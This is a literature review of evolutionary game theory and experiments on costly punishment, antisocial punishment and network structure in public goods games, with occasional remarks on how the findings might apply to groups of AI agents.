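To test this explanation, Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. The small cluster was surrounded by a thin protective layer of plain defectors, and it grew until it filled the lattice after 2,000 iterations. The large cluster had no such layer and shrank.

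This protection depends on punishment being fairly costly. If fining contributors costs almost nothing, plain defectors save little by not doing it, and the layer advances slowly. With a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, no strategy won. Antisocial punishers took sites from punishing cooperators, who took sites from plain defectors, who took sites from antisocial punishers. At a still lower cost, antisocial punishers can take over the whole lattice. Antisocial punishment does most harm when the cost is low relative to the fine, so raising the fine while the cost stays the same could hurt cooperation here even though cooperators punish too. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, however, punishing cooperators cannot beat even the plain defectors.

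The rescue also depends on luck at the start. On a lattice of 640,000 players, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, punishing cooperators nearly died out before one small cluster happened to end up inside an area of plain defectors and took over within 6,000 iterations. Earlier simulations by other researchers had found that antisocial punishment could prevent cooperation, which Szolnoki and Perc attribute to lattices that were too small. Their explanation is convincing for very large populations, but a group of a few dozen AI agents has little chance of producing such a cluster, so the earlier finding may be a better guide to how these small groups behave.

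### Fines that depend on the situation

Several lattice models let punishers vary the fine. In most of them, a heavier fine also costs the punisher more, which gives milder punishers an advantage they lack when the cost is fixed.

*Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013) introduced conditional punishers, who fine defectors in proportion to the number of punishers in the group, themselves included. In a group of five, a lone conditional punisher imposes a quarter of its full fine and pays a quarter of the full cost, while four of them facing one defector each impose the full fine. Conditional punishers competed with defectors, cooperators who never punished, and cooperators who always fined in full.

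Conditional punishers could establish themselves at lighter fines than constant punishers needed. At r = 3.8, they could also survive at punishment costs above about 0.56, where constant punishers could not. When the cost was low relative to the fine, constant punishers displaced conditional ones because they resisted defectors better.

In one run with r at 3.5, a fine of 0.58 and a cost of 0.9, a block of constant punishers kept every defector out but steadily shrank until it vanished. A block of conditional punishers grew even though it let defectors in along narrow cracks. Defectors in a crack soon had few contributors left to exploit, so their payoffs dropped and their neighbours stopped copying them. The conditional punishers outlasted the harsher constant punishers but never eliminated the defectors.

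Szolnoki and Perc also tested each type separately against defectors and plain cooperators, at r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.4. Conditional punishment started to work at a lighter fine, but as fines rose, constant punishment soon produced more cooperation. Conditional punishment produced more cooperation per unit of punishment cost, except where that cost was very low. A platform that wants as few defectors as possible could reasonably choose a different rule from one that wants to spend little on enforcement.

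#### Punishing only when defectors advance

In Perc and Szolnoki (2012), *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, nobody punishes at first. Whenever a defector converts a cooperator, all the other cooperators who share a group with the converted player raise their fine by one step. If defectors stop advancing, the fines fall by one step every second round. Punishers lose a fixed multiple of the fine they impose, so a heavier fine always reduces their own payoff more.

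Under this rule, punishment happens only along the borders between cooperators and defectors, and only briefly, but it can be very heavy. In one comparison at r = 2.8, a single step of punishment by all four other members of a group lowered a defector's payoff by 7.4, and lowered the punishers' payoffs by as much. Defectors took over the whole lattice when cooperators always fined at that level, even though Perc and Szolnoki had left out plain cooperators to make things easier for the punishers. Cooperators who fined only when defectors advanced took over the whole lattice.

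The shape of the border explains the difference. Defectors can exploit a ragged front. Short bursts of punishment straighten the front, which can then advance without fines. Constant punishers continue to bear the full cost of punishment wherever they meet defectors, and their front becomes more ragged.

If punishing costs as much as the fine, adaptive punishment cannot sustain cooperation below a synergy factor of 2.48, whatever the step size. If it costs twice as much as the fine, cooperators need a synergy factor of at least 3.74 to survive, the same as without punishment, but punishment still lowers the factor at which they can eliminate defectors from 5.49 to 3.99.

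#### Where to fine more heavily

When the adjustable punishers in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement* fine more heavily, they double both the fine and the cost. At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4, defectors lost their hold on the lattice at a fine of about 0.46 in the version that doubles fines where at least half of the group contributes, and at 0.54 in the version that doubles them where fewer than half do, a difference of about 15 per cent. (These are amounts per punisher, so they correspond to f = 1.84 and f = 2.16 in the main model.)

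The location matters because a punisher loses more when its group has more defectors. A group of five in which at least half contribute has at most two defectors, so a punisher imposing doubled fines loses at most four times the basic amount. Where fewer than half contribute, there are at least three defectors, and the punisher loses six to eight times that amount. At most one other contributor can help it punish, so each defector also loses less. In runs that began with four horizontal bands, one for each strategy, a fine of 0.5 eliminated the defectors in the first version and led to universal defection in the second.

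*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* also reports that in the first version, the share of punishers who adjust their fines peaks at a fine of about 0.51 and then declines. Overall cooperation does not decline with it, because constant punishers and plain cooperators replace them.

Other recent lattice studies found no fine beyond which cooperation fell. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment*, had an outside institution fine defectors only in groups with a poor average reputation. Cooperation rose with the fine and with the reputation a group needed to avoid it. But they tested fines only up to 0.75, and no player gave up any payoff to punish. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares a lattice without punishment to one with a punishment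 of 2 and finds more cooperation in the second. Comparing only two values cannot show whether cooperation peaks between or above them.

### Lower cooperation and lower total payoff

A fine can raise cooperation and still lower average payoffs, because no other player receives what the defector and the punishers lose. On the lattice at r = 3.8, each contributor adds 2.8 to total payoffs in each of its five groups, or 14 altogether. A lone defector among punishing cooperators withholds that 14, and punishing it destroys a further 5(f + c), where f is the fine and c is the cost of punishing. With f = 0.3 and c = 0.1, punishment destroys only 2. If f + c exceeds 2.8, punishment destroys more than the defector withholds.

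Whether this matters depends on how many defectors remain. Once punishing cooperators have eliminated them all, nobody is fined, so even a very large fine doesn't reduce total payoff. In the alliance of plain cooperators and punishing defectors, however, the punishers are themselves defectors and keep fining each other indefinitely. Total payoff may therefore start to fall at a lighter fine than cooperation does, though Helbing and colleagues report only the share of each strategy.

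In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) calculated cooperation and total payoff for a well-mixed population of 50 players in a two-person game. Punishers were cooperators who paid 1 to fine a defector. Players occasionally switched to a random strategy, so defectors kept appearing. Raising the fine, up to five times the punisher's cost, usually lowered total payoff, even though heavier fines generally favoured cooperation. More frequent random switching made peer punishment even more wasteful.

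Han and colleagues also studied an institution that could take 3 from a defector for every 1 it spent. Total payoff, after subtracting the institution's spending, was highest at a fine of about 1.6, when only about 80 per cent of players cooperated. Heavier fines increased cooperation but lowered total payoff. These results come from a population without fixed neighbours, so they do not show which fine would be best on a lattice.

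Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, found a similar conflict between cooperation and total payoff on a lattice of 10,000 players. Players could punish defectors, reward cooperators or do neither. Cooperation was highest when these acts had a large effect and took little from the player's own payoff, and punishers did more to sustain it than rewarders did. But defectors survived in every outcome, so the fines never stopped, and rewarders were better for total payoff. The study varied the size of the fine and the reward together, so its results don't show how much a heavier fine alone would have reduced total payoff.

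## Theory: which features of a neighbourhood clustering needs

On the lattice, punishing cooperators survive by ending up next to each other. Four features of the lattice could be responsible for this clustering: each player has few partners, keeps the same ones throughout, shares many of them with its neighbours, and copies only from players it also plays with. A network of AI agents may have only some of these features, so it matters which ones clustering depends on.

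Helbing and colleagues consider only the first of these, small group size, crucial. Taken literally, this conflicts with the result that defectors win in random groups of five, which are as small as those on the lattice. Elsewhere they write of a "fixed and finite" neighbourhood, which adds stable partners to the crucial features. They did not test copying separately.

Most of the theory on these features leaves out punishment. It is still relevant to punishers, who also need to meet others like themselves. But cooperators who punish may survive on a network where those who don't punish cannot, as happens on the lattice at synergy factors below 3.74.

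### Few partners, and the same ones

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how many partners cooperation can tolerate in a simpler game between pairs. A cooperator pays a cost c for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. Defectors pay nothing. (Here c is the cost of helping, not of punishing.) If every player has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

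b/c > k.

With four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times what the helper gives up, and with 50 neighbours, more than 50 times.

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors in a population of N, has a greater than 1/N chance of eventually taking over. A strategy that made no difference to payoffs would have a 1/N chance.

The rule assumes a network that never changes and a population much larger than k. It also assumes that strategies spread when a random player gives up its own and copies a neighbour's, with only a slight preference for neighbours that earn more.

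The rule follows from copying, which makes neighbours alike. When a cooperator and a defector compete to pass their strategies to a player between them, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. That extra cooperator adds b to its payoff. The cooperator also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b is greater than kc.

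Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule by running a million simulations per setting, with 100 or 500 players who each had between 2 and 10 neighbours. The rule fitted the results well on rings, lattices and random networks, though in small populations b/c had to be somewhat higher than k.

The condition for cooperation depends on how players copy strategies. If a player may also keep its own strategy, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c must exceed k + 2, which is 6 for four neighbours. If a player is instead chosen for its success and its strategy replaces a random neighbour's, selection never favours cooperation. The lattice simulations use a different copying formula. With that formula and groups of two, Szolnoki and colleagues found that the square lattice does not help cooperators when payoffs barely influence copying. The synergy factor must then exceed the group size, as in a well-mixed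 population. So b/c > k is a guide to the effect of adding partners, but I would not use it to derive exact limits for fines or synergy factors.

Partners may also differ in importance. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replaced the number of neighbours with an "effective degree", which accounts for the strength of each link. An agent that has hundreds of contacts but deals mostly with five of them could be closer to a player with five neighbours than to one with hundreds.

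Having few partners does little to help contributors if those partners keep changing at random, because contributors and defectors then meet the same mix of players, as in a well-mixed population. Small groups still help a little, because a contributor gets back a larger share of its own contribution. At r = 3.8, a contribution of 1 in a group of three returns 1.27 to the contributor, so the dilemma disappears. In any group larger than r, contributors need stable partners to form clusters.

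### Partners who share partners

On a lattice, two neighbours usually have partners in common. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) compared a lattice of 10,000 players, each with eight neighbours, to a random network that removed this overlap but still gave every player eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned T, and all other payoffs were zero. Each player copied the highest earner nearby, and the figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

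When T was 1.1, about 94 per cent of players cooperated on the lattice and 92 per cent on the random network. At 1.45, 88 per cent cooperated on the lattice but only 19 per cent on the random network, and at 1.5 the figures were 90 and 7 per cent. Above about 1.67, cooperation nearly disappeared on both, although slightly more survived on the random network.

The difference comes from the shapes that cooperators can form. In a three-by-three block on the lattice, a cooperator in the middle of a side has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. The best-placed defector outside has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, so the block grows when T is below 5/3. A random network has almost no such blocks, because a player's neighbours are seldom linked to each other. Most clusters that last there are stars, in which one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, and these rarely form by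 chance.

Segovia-Martin's players never made mistakes in copying, which makes shared partners especially important. According to *Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, which compares networks with four neighbours per player, cooperators die out without copying errors if no two neighbours share a neighbour. In networks where triangles of mutual neighbours overlap throughout, cooperators do best without errors. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* conjectures that the same holds for all networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. Some randomness in copying lets cooperators survive without triangles.

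Public goods games partly make up for a lack of triangles in the network, because two players who are not linked directly still affect each other's payoffs if they belong to the same group. Szolnoki and colleagues tested this on square and honeycomb lattices and on a random network with four neighbours per player, none of which has many triangles. In pairwise games, cooperators needed a moderate amount of copying error. When each group consisted of a player and all its neighbours, cooperators did best with almost none, as they do on networks full of triangles. This is probably why changing the layout had little effect in Helbing and colleagues' work.

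Overlap between groups may still matter in group games. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, compared four fixed arrangements in which every player belonged to five groups of five. They built the groups from a ring, a square lattice or a random network, or entirely at random. Arrangements with more overlap generally had at least as much cooperation as those with less. However, more overlap also gives each player fewer different partners, with 8 on the ring, 12 on the lattice, about 16 on the random network and about 20 in random groups. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of shared partners from the effect of having fewer partners.

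Neither study includes punishment. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, whose well-mixed result was described earlier, also solved the public goods game with punishment for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. They found a threshold fine above which punishment either eliminates defectors or leads to a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Their calculation does not depend on a grid, so punishers apparently don't need the lattice's exact geometry, and shared partners seem helpful rather than necessary.

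### Copying only from partners

The fourth feature is easy to overlook, since most models build it in. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each player two sets of contacts. A player plays with h others, its neighbours in the interaction network, and copies from g others, its neighbours in the copying network. The number who belong to both sets is l. Under the same assumptions as before, selection favours cooperation when

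b/c > hg/l.

The reasoning behind the simpler rule also leads to this formula. Players become alike only through copying, so a player's strategy is more common than average only among the l partners it also copies from. On average, a cooperator competing with a defector now has l/g more cooperating partners than the defector, rather than one more. These extra partners add bl/g to its payoff, while helping all h of its partners subtracts ch. The gain exceeds the loss when b/c > hg/l. If h, g and l all equal k, the condition is again b/c > k.

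The table shows what happens to a player with four partners as the two networks separate, along with one case of many partners.

| Partners (h) | Players it copies from (g) | In both sets (l) | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | no value is enough |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 100 |

In the first four rows, the player has four partners and copies from four models. As the overlap between the two groups shrinks, so does the chance of cooperation. In the fifth row, the player copies from all its partners and 96 strangers, and it needs the same ratio as a player with 100 partners who copies from only four of them.

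Local interaction is therefore not enough when players copy successful strategies from anywhere. If a player's models include all its partners, l equals h and the threshold is simply g, the number of models. Four partners then offer no more protection than a thousand. (The formula assumes that g is much smaller than the population, so it gives the direction of the effect and not an exact figure for copying from everyone.)

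The simulations fitted the formula well after a correction for population size. In populations of 100, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit had to be about 0.018 lower than predicted, which raises a benefit-to-cost threshold of 12 to about 15. Small groups of agents would therefore face a stricter condition than the table suggests.

Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco's reasoning also applies to punishers, which their model did not include. On the lattice, copying neighbours separates punishing cooperators from plain ones. If players instead copy people they never meet, a punisher has as many defectors among its partners as a plain cooperator does, and the second-order free-rider problem returns.

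*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2023) provides a partial counter-example. In its simulations, 1,000 players played public goods games with their neighbours, of whom they had four on average. Players could copy anyone within a certain number of steps on the network. As that distance grew, cooperation first fell, as the formula would suggest, then stopped falling and in some cases partly recovered.

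The plotted example has a synergy factor of 5, and a player with four neighbours forms a group of five. Such a player gets its whole contribution back, so there is hardly a dilemma left, and I doubt that cooperation would still recover at a synergy factor like 3.8. Widening the groups had a much clearer effect. In these simulations, cooperation vanished as soon as groups extended beyond immediate neighbours.

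A more important exception arises when players copy another player's partners as well as its strategy. *Evolutionary set theory* describes players who play only within their groups but may copy anyone in the population. When they copy a player, they also join its groups, so cooperators gather in the same groups even though copying is global. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reports that cooperation requires a lower b/c when there are more groups relative to the number each player joins. The required b/c is lowest when players switch groups at random at a moderate rate. For AI agents, this would mean that cloning a successful agent into the same project has a different effect from pasting its instructions into an agent elsewhere.

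### Random links, shortcuts and hubs

Real networks are seldom regular. A small-world network is a lattice in which a few long-distance links replace local ones, so that any two players are only a few steps apart. Replacing links leaves the average number of neighbours unchanged, and if there are few shortcuts, most linked players still have neighbours in common. One would expect cooperation to fall between its levels on the lattice and the random network in Segovia-Martin's comparison, probably nearer the lattice. The risk to cooperation is greater if information about successful strategies also travels along the shortcuts, because players then copy from further away.

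In a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many links and most players have only a few. Hubs can help cooperation because they play in many groups, earn a lot and attract imitators. When a hub cooperates, its imitators contribute to its groups and it earns still more, whereas a defecting hub loses income as its imitators stop contributing, until a cooperator replaces it. Peña and Rochat note that the benefit to cooperation is large when each cooperator splits one fixed contribution among all its groups, and only moderate when it contributes the same amount to each group, as in the lattice models with punishment.

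This advantage also depends on who copies whom. In the standard model, two players who meet only in a hub's group do not copy each other. Peña and Rochat let players copy anyone they played with, which is arguably more natural, and cooperation fell so far that hubs no longer gave any advantage. Part of the advantage returned when players more often copied those they met in many groups or in small ones.

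Hubs also make the outcome less predictable. When every player belonged to the same number of groups, an intermediate level of cooperation usually meant that cooperators and defectors coexisted. With hubs, some runs usually ended in full cooperation and others in full defection, depending on which strategy most hubs had. An average over many runs is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen on a single platform.

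Whether hubs help cooperation can depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. Inaba and Akiyama point out that hubs help in models that begin with many cooperators, while some studies that begin with one find that uneven networks can hinder cooperation. A lone cooperator tends to die out before it can form a cluster around a hub. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises with its number of neighbours.

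How often hubs update their strategies also matters. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, b/c must exceed roughly the average number of neighbours on large uneven networks if everyone updates equally often. The threshold is lower if well-connected players update less often, and higher if they update more often. None of this work on hubs includes punishment. A hub that punished would pay for it in every group with a defector, which could easily offset its higher income.

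### When neighbours hinder cooperation

Clustering helps only if cooperators benefit from having other cooperators as neighbours. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either can clear it. Suppose each driver gains 2 from getting home and loses 1 by clearing the road alone, or 0.5 if both clear it. Each driver then does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the other driver clears the road, sitting still earns 2 and helping earns 1.5. If the other driver sits still, clearing the road earns 1 and sitting still earns 0.

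In a well-mixed population playing the snowdrift game with these payoffs, two-thirds of players end up cooperating. On a lattice, copying puts cooperators next to each other, where each would earn more by defecting. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in this game. The copying rules that favour cooperation are also different. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco found that selection can favour snowdrift cooperators even if nobody copies a partner, and that cooperators do better when players have more models to copy than partners to play.

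If the fine is heavy enough for one punisher to deter a player who calculates its own best move, a second punisher adds no deterrence, and each would prefer to leave the punishing to the other. Among agents that reason this way, punishment could stop even in a neighbourhood full of punishers.

### Substitutes for a neighbourhood

Neighbourhoods matter mainly because they make players more likely to meet others with the same strategy. Players can also achieve this by choosing their partners. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, players can replace unsatisfactory partners, and cooperation wins if they do so quickly enough compared with how fast strategies spread. In *Cooperators Unite!*, cooperators link preferentially to each other, which supports cooperation particularly well in medium-sized groups. Partners change in both cases, so stable ties are not essential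 as long as the changes are selective.

These two models concern only cooperation. Leaving a defector is a kind of sanction, but no agent in either model pays to fine another, and neither model explains why fining would persist.

Exclusion comes closer to costly punishment. Sasaki and Uchida studied players who pay to shut defectors out of a group's benefits. In a group of five with one defector, r = 3.8 and contributions of 1, each contributor receives 3.04 from the pool. If someone expels the defector before the pool is shared, each receives 3.8. The excluder gains 0.76 and comes out ahead if excluding costs less than that and nobody else would have done it. A fine brings the punisher no such return. Sasaki and Uchida found that in a well-mixed population, costly exclusion could spread from a few players and withstand second-order free-riders.

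Reputation can sustain cooperation with or without fines. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in 2004 that players can keep contributions going by refusing to help those known not to contribute. Refusing saves the cost of helping, so this avoids the second-order free-rider problem without costly punishment. Karl Sigmund, Hauert and Martin Nowak found in 2001 that reputation could also help cooperators who punish become established in a two-player game without neighbours, because players behaved better towards known punishers, who might fine them. Brandt and colleagues found a similar benefit on the lattice. Both of these results depend on other players learning who punishes.

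The third substitute is the option not to take part. Well-mixed simulations by Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues provide direct evidence for it under costly peer punishment. When defectors are common, players who sit out earn more than those who take part. As more players leave, the remaining groups shrink. At the simulations' synergy factor of 3, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor in a group of two, so cooperation becomes profitable again and contributors recover. Defectors then become common again, and the cycle repeats.

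Each turn of this cycle gives punishing cooperators another chance to take over. Once they have, defectors and players who sit out cannot easily displace them, and cooperators who don't punish replace them only by slow drift.

The result is less secure than it looks because that model did not let defectors fine contributors. In 2011, David Rand and Nowak added this antisocial punishment and also let players who sat out punish and be punished. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation. Among AI agents, freedom to leave may protect punishers only if the platform also restricts whom agents can fine.

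## Experiments with people: punishment in groups and on networks

On the lattice, punishing cooperators survive because players copy neighbours who earn more. People may do that too, but they can also plan ahead, return favours or take revenge. Experiments with people show whether fines and fixed neighbours still support cooperation when players don't have to follow a copying rule.

### Fines in groups of four

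*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) introduced the design that many later studies follow. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the synergy factor is 1.6 and a contributor loses 0.6 on each token. Players then see what the others contributed and can assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Each point reduces the target's income from that round by 10 per cent. The first point costs the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

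Without fines, contributions fell over ten rounds, and between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round. With fines, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. In groups that kept the same members throughout, 82.5 per cent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round.

In a fixed group, a punisher may get the money back. If a fined player contributes 1 token more in each of the nine remaining rounds, the punisher receives an extra 3.6 tokens in return for a first punishment point that cost 1. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the experimental evidence comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect to gain on balance. But Fehr and Gächter also reshuffled the groups at random every round, so that any improvement mostly benefited strangers. People still paid to fine others, which Fehr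 and Gächter attribute to anger at free-riders.

Ten rounds are too few to settle the theorists' problem, since second-order free-riders displace punishers only slowly.

### Fines against contributors

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008, *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*) ran almost the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point now cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. A player who contributed nothing saved 12 tokens, so four points cancelled the gain.

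The table lists average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for the four cities that contributed most when fines were possible and the four that contributed least.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

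Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence is weak for some of those 11. They made no significant difference in the other five.

Players in every city fined low contributors, and to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, players fined high contributors as heavily as low ones. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (at −1, one ranking would be the exact reverse of the other). Across all groups, an extra point of average antisocial punishment in a group was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 lower after allowing for differences between cities. An extra point of punishment against low contributors was associated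 with contributions only about half a token higher.

Revenge explains part of this, since players fined in one round did more antisocial fining in the next. They never learned who had fined them, but they could guess that high contributors had. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, although comparing 16 cities cannot show what caused what.

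A group of four has no room for the layer of plain defectors that shielded cooperators from antisocial punishers on Szolnoki and Perc's lattice.

The damage also depends on how contributions combine. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment hurt cooperation in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution determined the result for the whole group, fines raised contributions substantially and people needed fewer of them. A chain of software agents in which one careless step spoils the output looks more like the second game.

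Fines can lower a group's total income even when they increase contributions. At the rates in Herrmann and colleagues' game, each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total income and each punishment point destroys 4, so a point must raise contributions by almost seven tokens before the group gains. According to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, groups are likely to gain overall if they play for longer or coordinate their fines. As its title indicates, people also use fines to uphold norms that harm the group.

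### When the target can hit back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, made revenge easier by telling players who had fined them and then letting them fine those people in return.

With groups reshuffled every round, players contributed an average of 3.6 tokens when they could not fine each other. With fines and retaliation, the three sessions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens, or about 5.0 overall. (The paper gives an overall average of 3.8, which does not match its session figures.) In a small control session without the retaliation stage, fines raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4 tokens, and in Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups they had raised contributions from 3.7 to 11.5. Retaliation therefore removed most of the benefit of fines. Contributions also declined from round to round, and in the last round the most common choice was to contribute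 nothing.

Players retaliated after only a quarter of the 136 fines. The threat of retaliation did more harm than retaliation itself, because it made people reluctant to fine. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that cooperation broke down and that groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

Giving one player more power does not necessarily make punishment effective. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated two-person game. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them more likely to cooperate, and under some conditions it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

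### Whether people form clusters

In all of these games, players belong to one group at a time, and in the four-person games any player can fine any other group member. *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (2010) describes this as a gap in earlier research, because real social networks limit who can observe and punish whom. Other experimenters have fixed who meets whom, at first without allowing fines.

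In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and another 604 on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Most players were at schools across the Spanish region of Aragón. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

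Simulations with such payoffs had predicted a high level of cooperation, especially on the network with hubs. In the experiment, cooperation on both networks fell quickly from about 60 per cent to 40, then slowly to about 30. When the researchers reshuffled everybody's neighbours each round, cooperation was at that low level from the start.

The players could see what their neighbours earned, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next. So, unlike players in the lattice models, they did not copy higher earners. They reacted to their neighbours' behaviour. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too, while players who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when many neighbours had.

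In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) examined the choices of 400 people on smaller lattices, some fixed and some reshuffled. They found that the way people updated their strategies did not promote cooperation there either.

Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found a network that did help sustain cooperation. They arranged players in a ring, each with two, four or six neighbours. Cooperating cost a player 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 2, 4 or 6. According to the theory of Ohtsuki and colleagues, cooperation should succeed when this ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, k.

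Among 1,163 people playing online for 15 rounds, cooperation levelled off and cooperators formed clusters when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was greater than the number of neighbours (k). Otherwise, cooperation kept falling and no clusters formed. Cooperation also declined in games where b/c was greater than k if the researchers reshuffled the ring every round, so the payoffs alone did not produce the effect. A 50-round laboratory experiment with 109 people, two neighbours each and a ratio of 6, showed the same difference between fixed and reshuffled rings.

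Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments had used benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) too low for their number of neighbours (k). The Spanish experiment is an exception, because its payoffs correspond to a ratio of 5.67, well above the lattice's four neighbours and the other network's average of 3.13. Rand and colleagues note that the experiment ran each network only once, and suggest that its high-school students may have tried more moves at random, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. In their own experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14.1 per cent otherwise.

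People might also follow the b/c > k rule without copying anyone. When the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, one cooperative neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so a person who only wants to avoid a loss can keep cooperating. This cannot be the full explanation, because cooperation declined in the Spanish game although cooperators never made a loss, even when all their neighbours defected.

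People cooperate more still when they can choose their neighbours. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high if players could change their links often. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation failed when links changed only rarely.

### Adding fines to a network

Fixed neighbours and fines can each help sustain cooperation. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the two together do better than either alone, with 225 undergraduates at two Chinese universities who played for 50 rounds.

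Each player had two opponents. In one version, the opponents were random and changed every round. In another, they were fixed neighbours on a ring. A third version kept the ring and added the option to punish. Cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the opponent 3. Defecting earned the player 1 and took 1 from the opponent. Punishing cost the player 1 and took 4 from the opponent.

| Median result | Random opponents | Fixed neighbours | Fixed neighbours with punishment |
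|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4% | 38% | 37% |
| Defection | 96% | 62% | 52% |
| Punishment | not available | not available | 7% |
| Payoff per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

Placing players on a fixed ring greatly increased cooperation, but adding punishment did not increase it further. Players used punishment mostly in place of defection. After the first ten rounds, cooperation rose slightly on the ring without punishment and fell slightly on the ring with it. When punishment was available, cooperators were less clustered and the median payoff fell to about what players earned with random opponents.

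Much of that drop comes directly from the points that punishment destroys. Each act of punishment destroys 5 points in total, while each act of cooperation creates 2. If players punish 7 per cent of the time and have two neighbours, they lose roughly 0.7 points each per round, out of the total drop of 0.94.

With four neighbours instead of two, median cooperation was only 9.0 per cent without punishment and 9.4 per cent with it. The more cooperative players earned no more than the others when punishment was unavailable, and less than the others when it was available.

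Li and colleagues offer three explanations. A player may mean a fine as a demand to cooperate, but the target may take it as an attack and retaliate, which makes it harder for cooperators to recognise each other. Repeated fines may also discourage people so much that they stop playing carefully. And once fines have reduced everyone's earnings, players can no longer learn from experience that cooperation pays. The data on clustering and payoffs fit these explanations, but the experiment did not test them separately.

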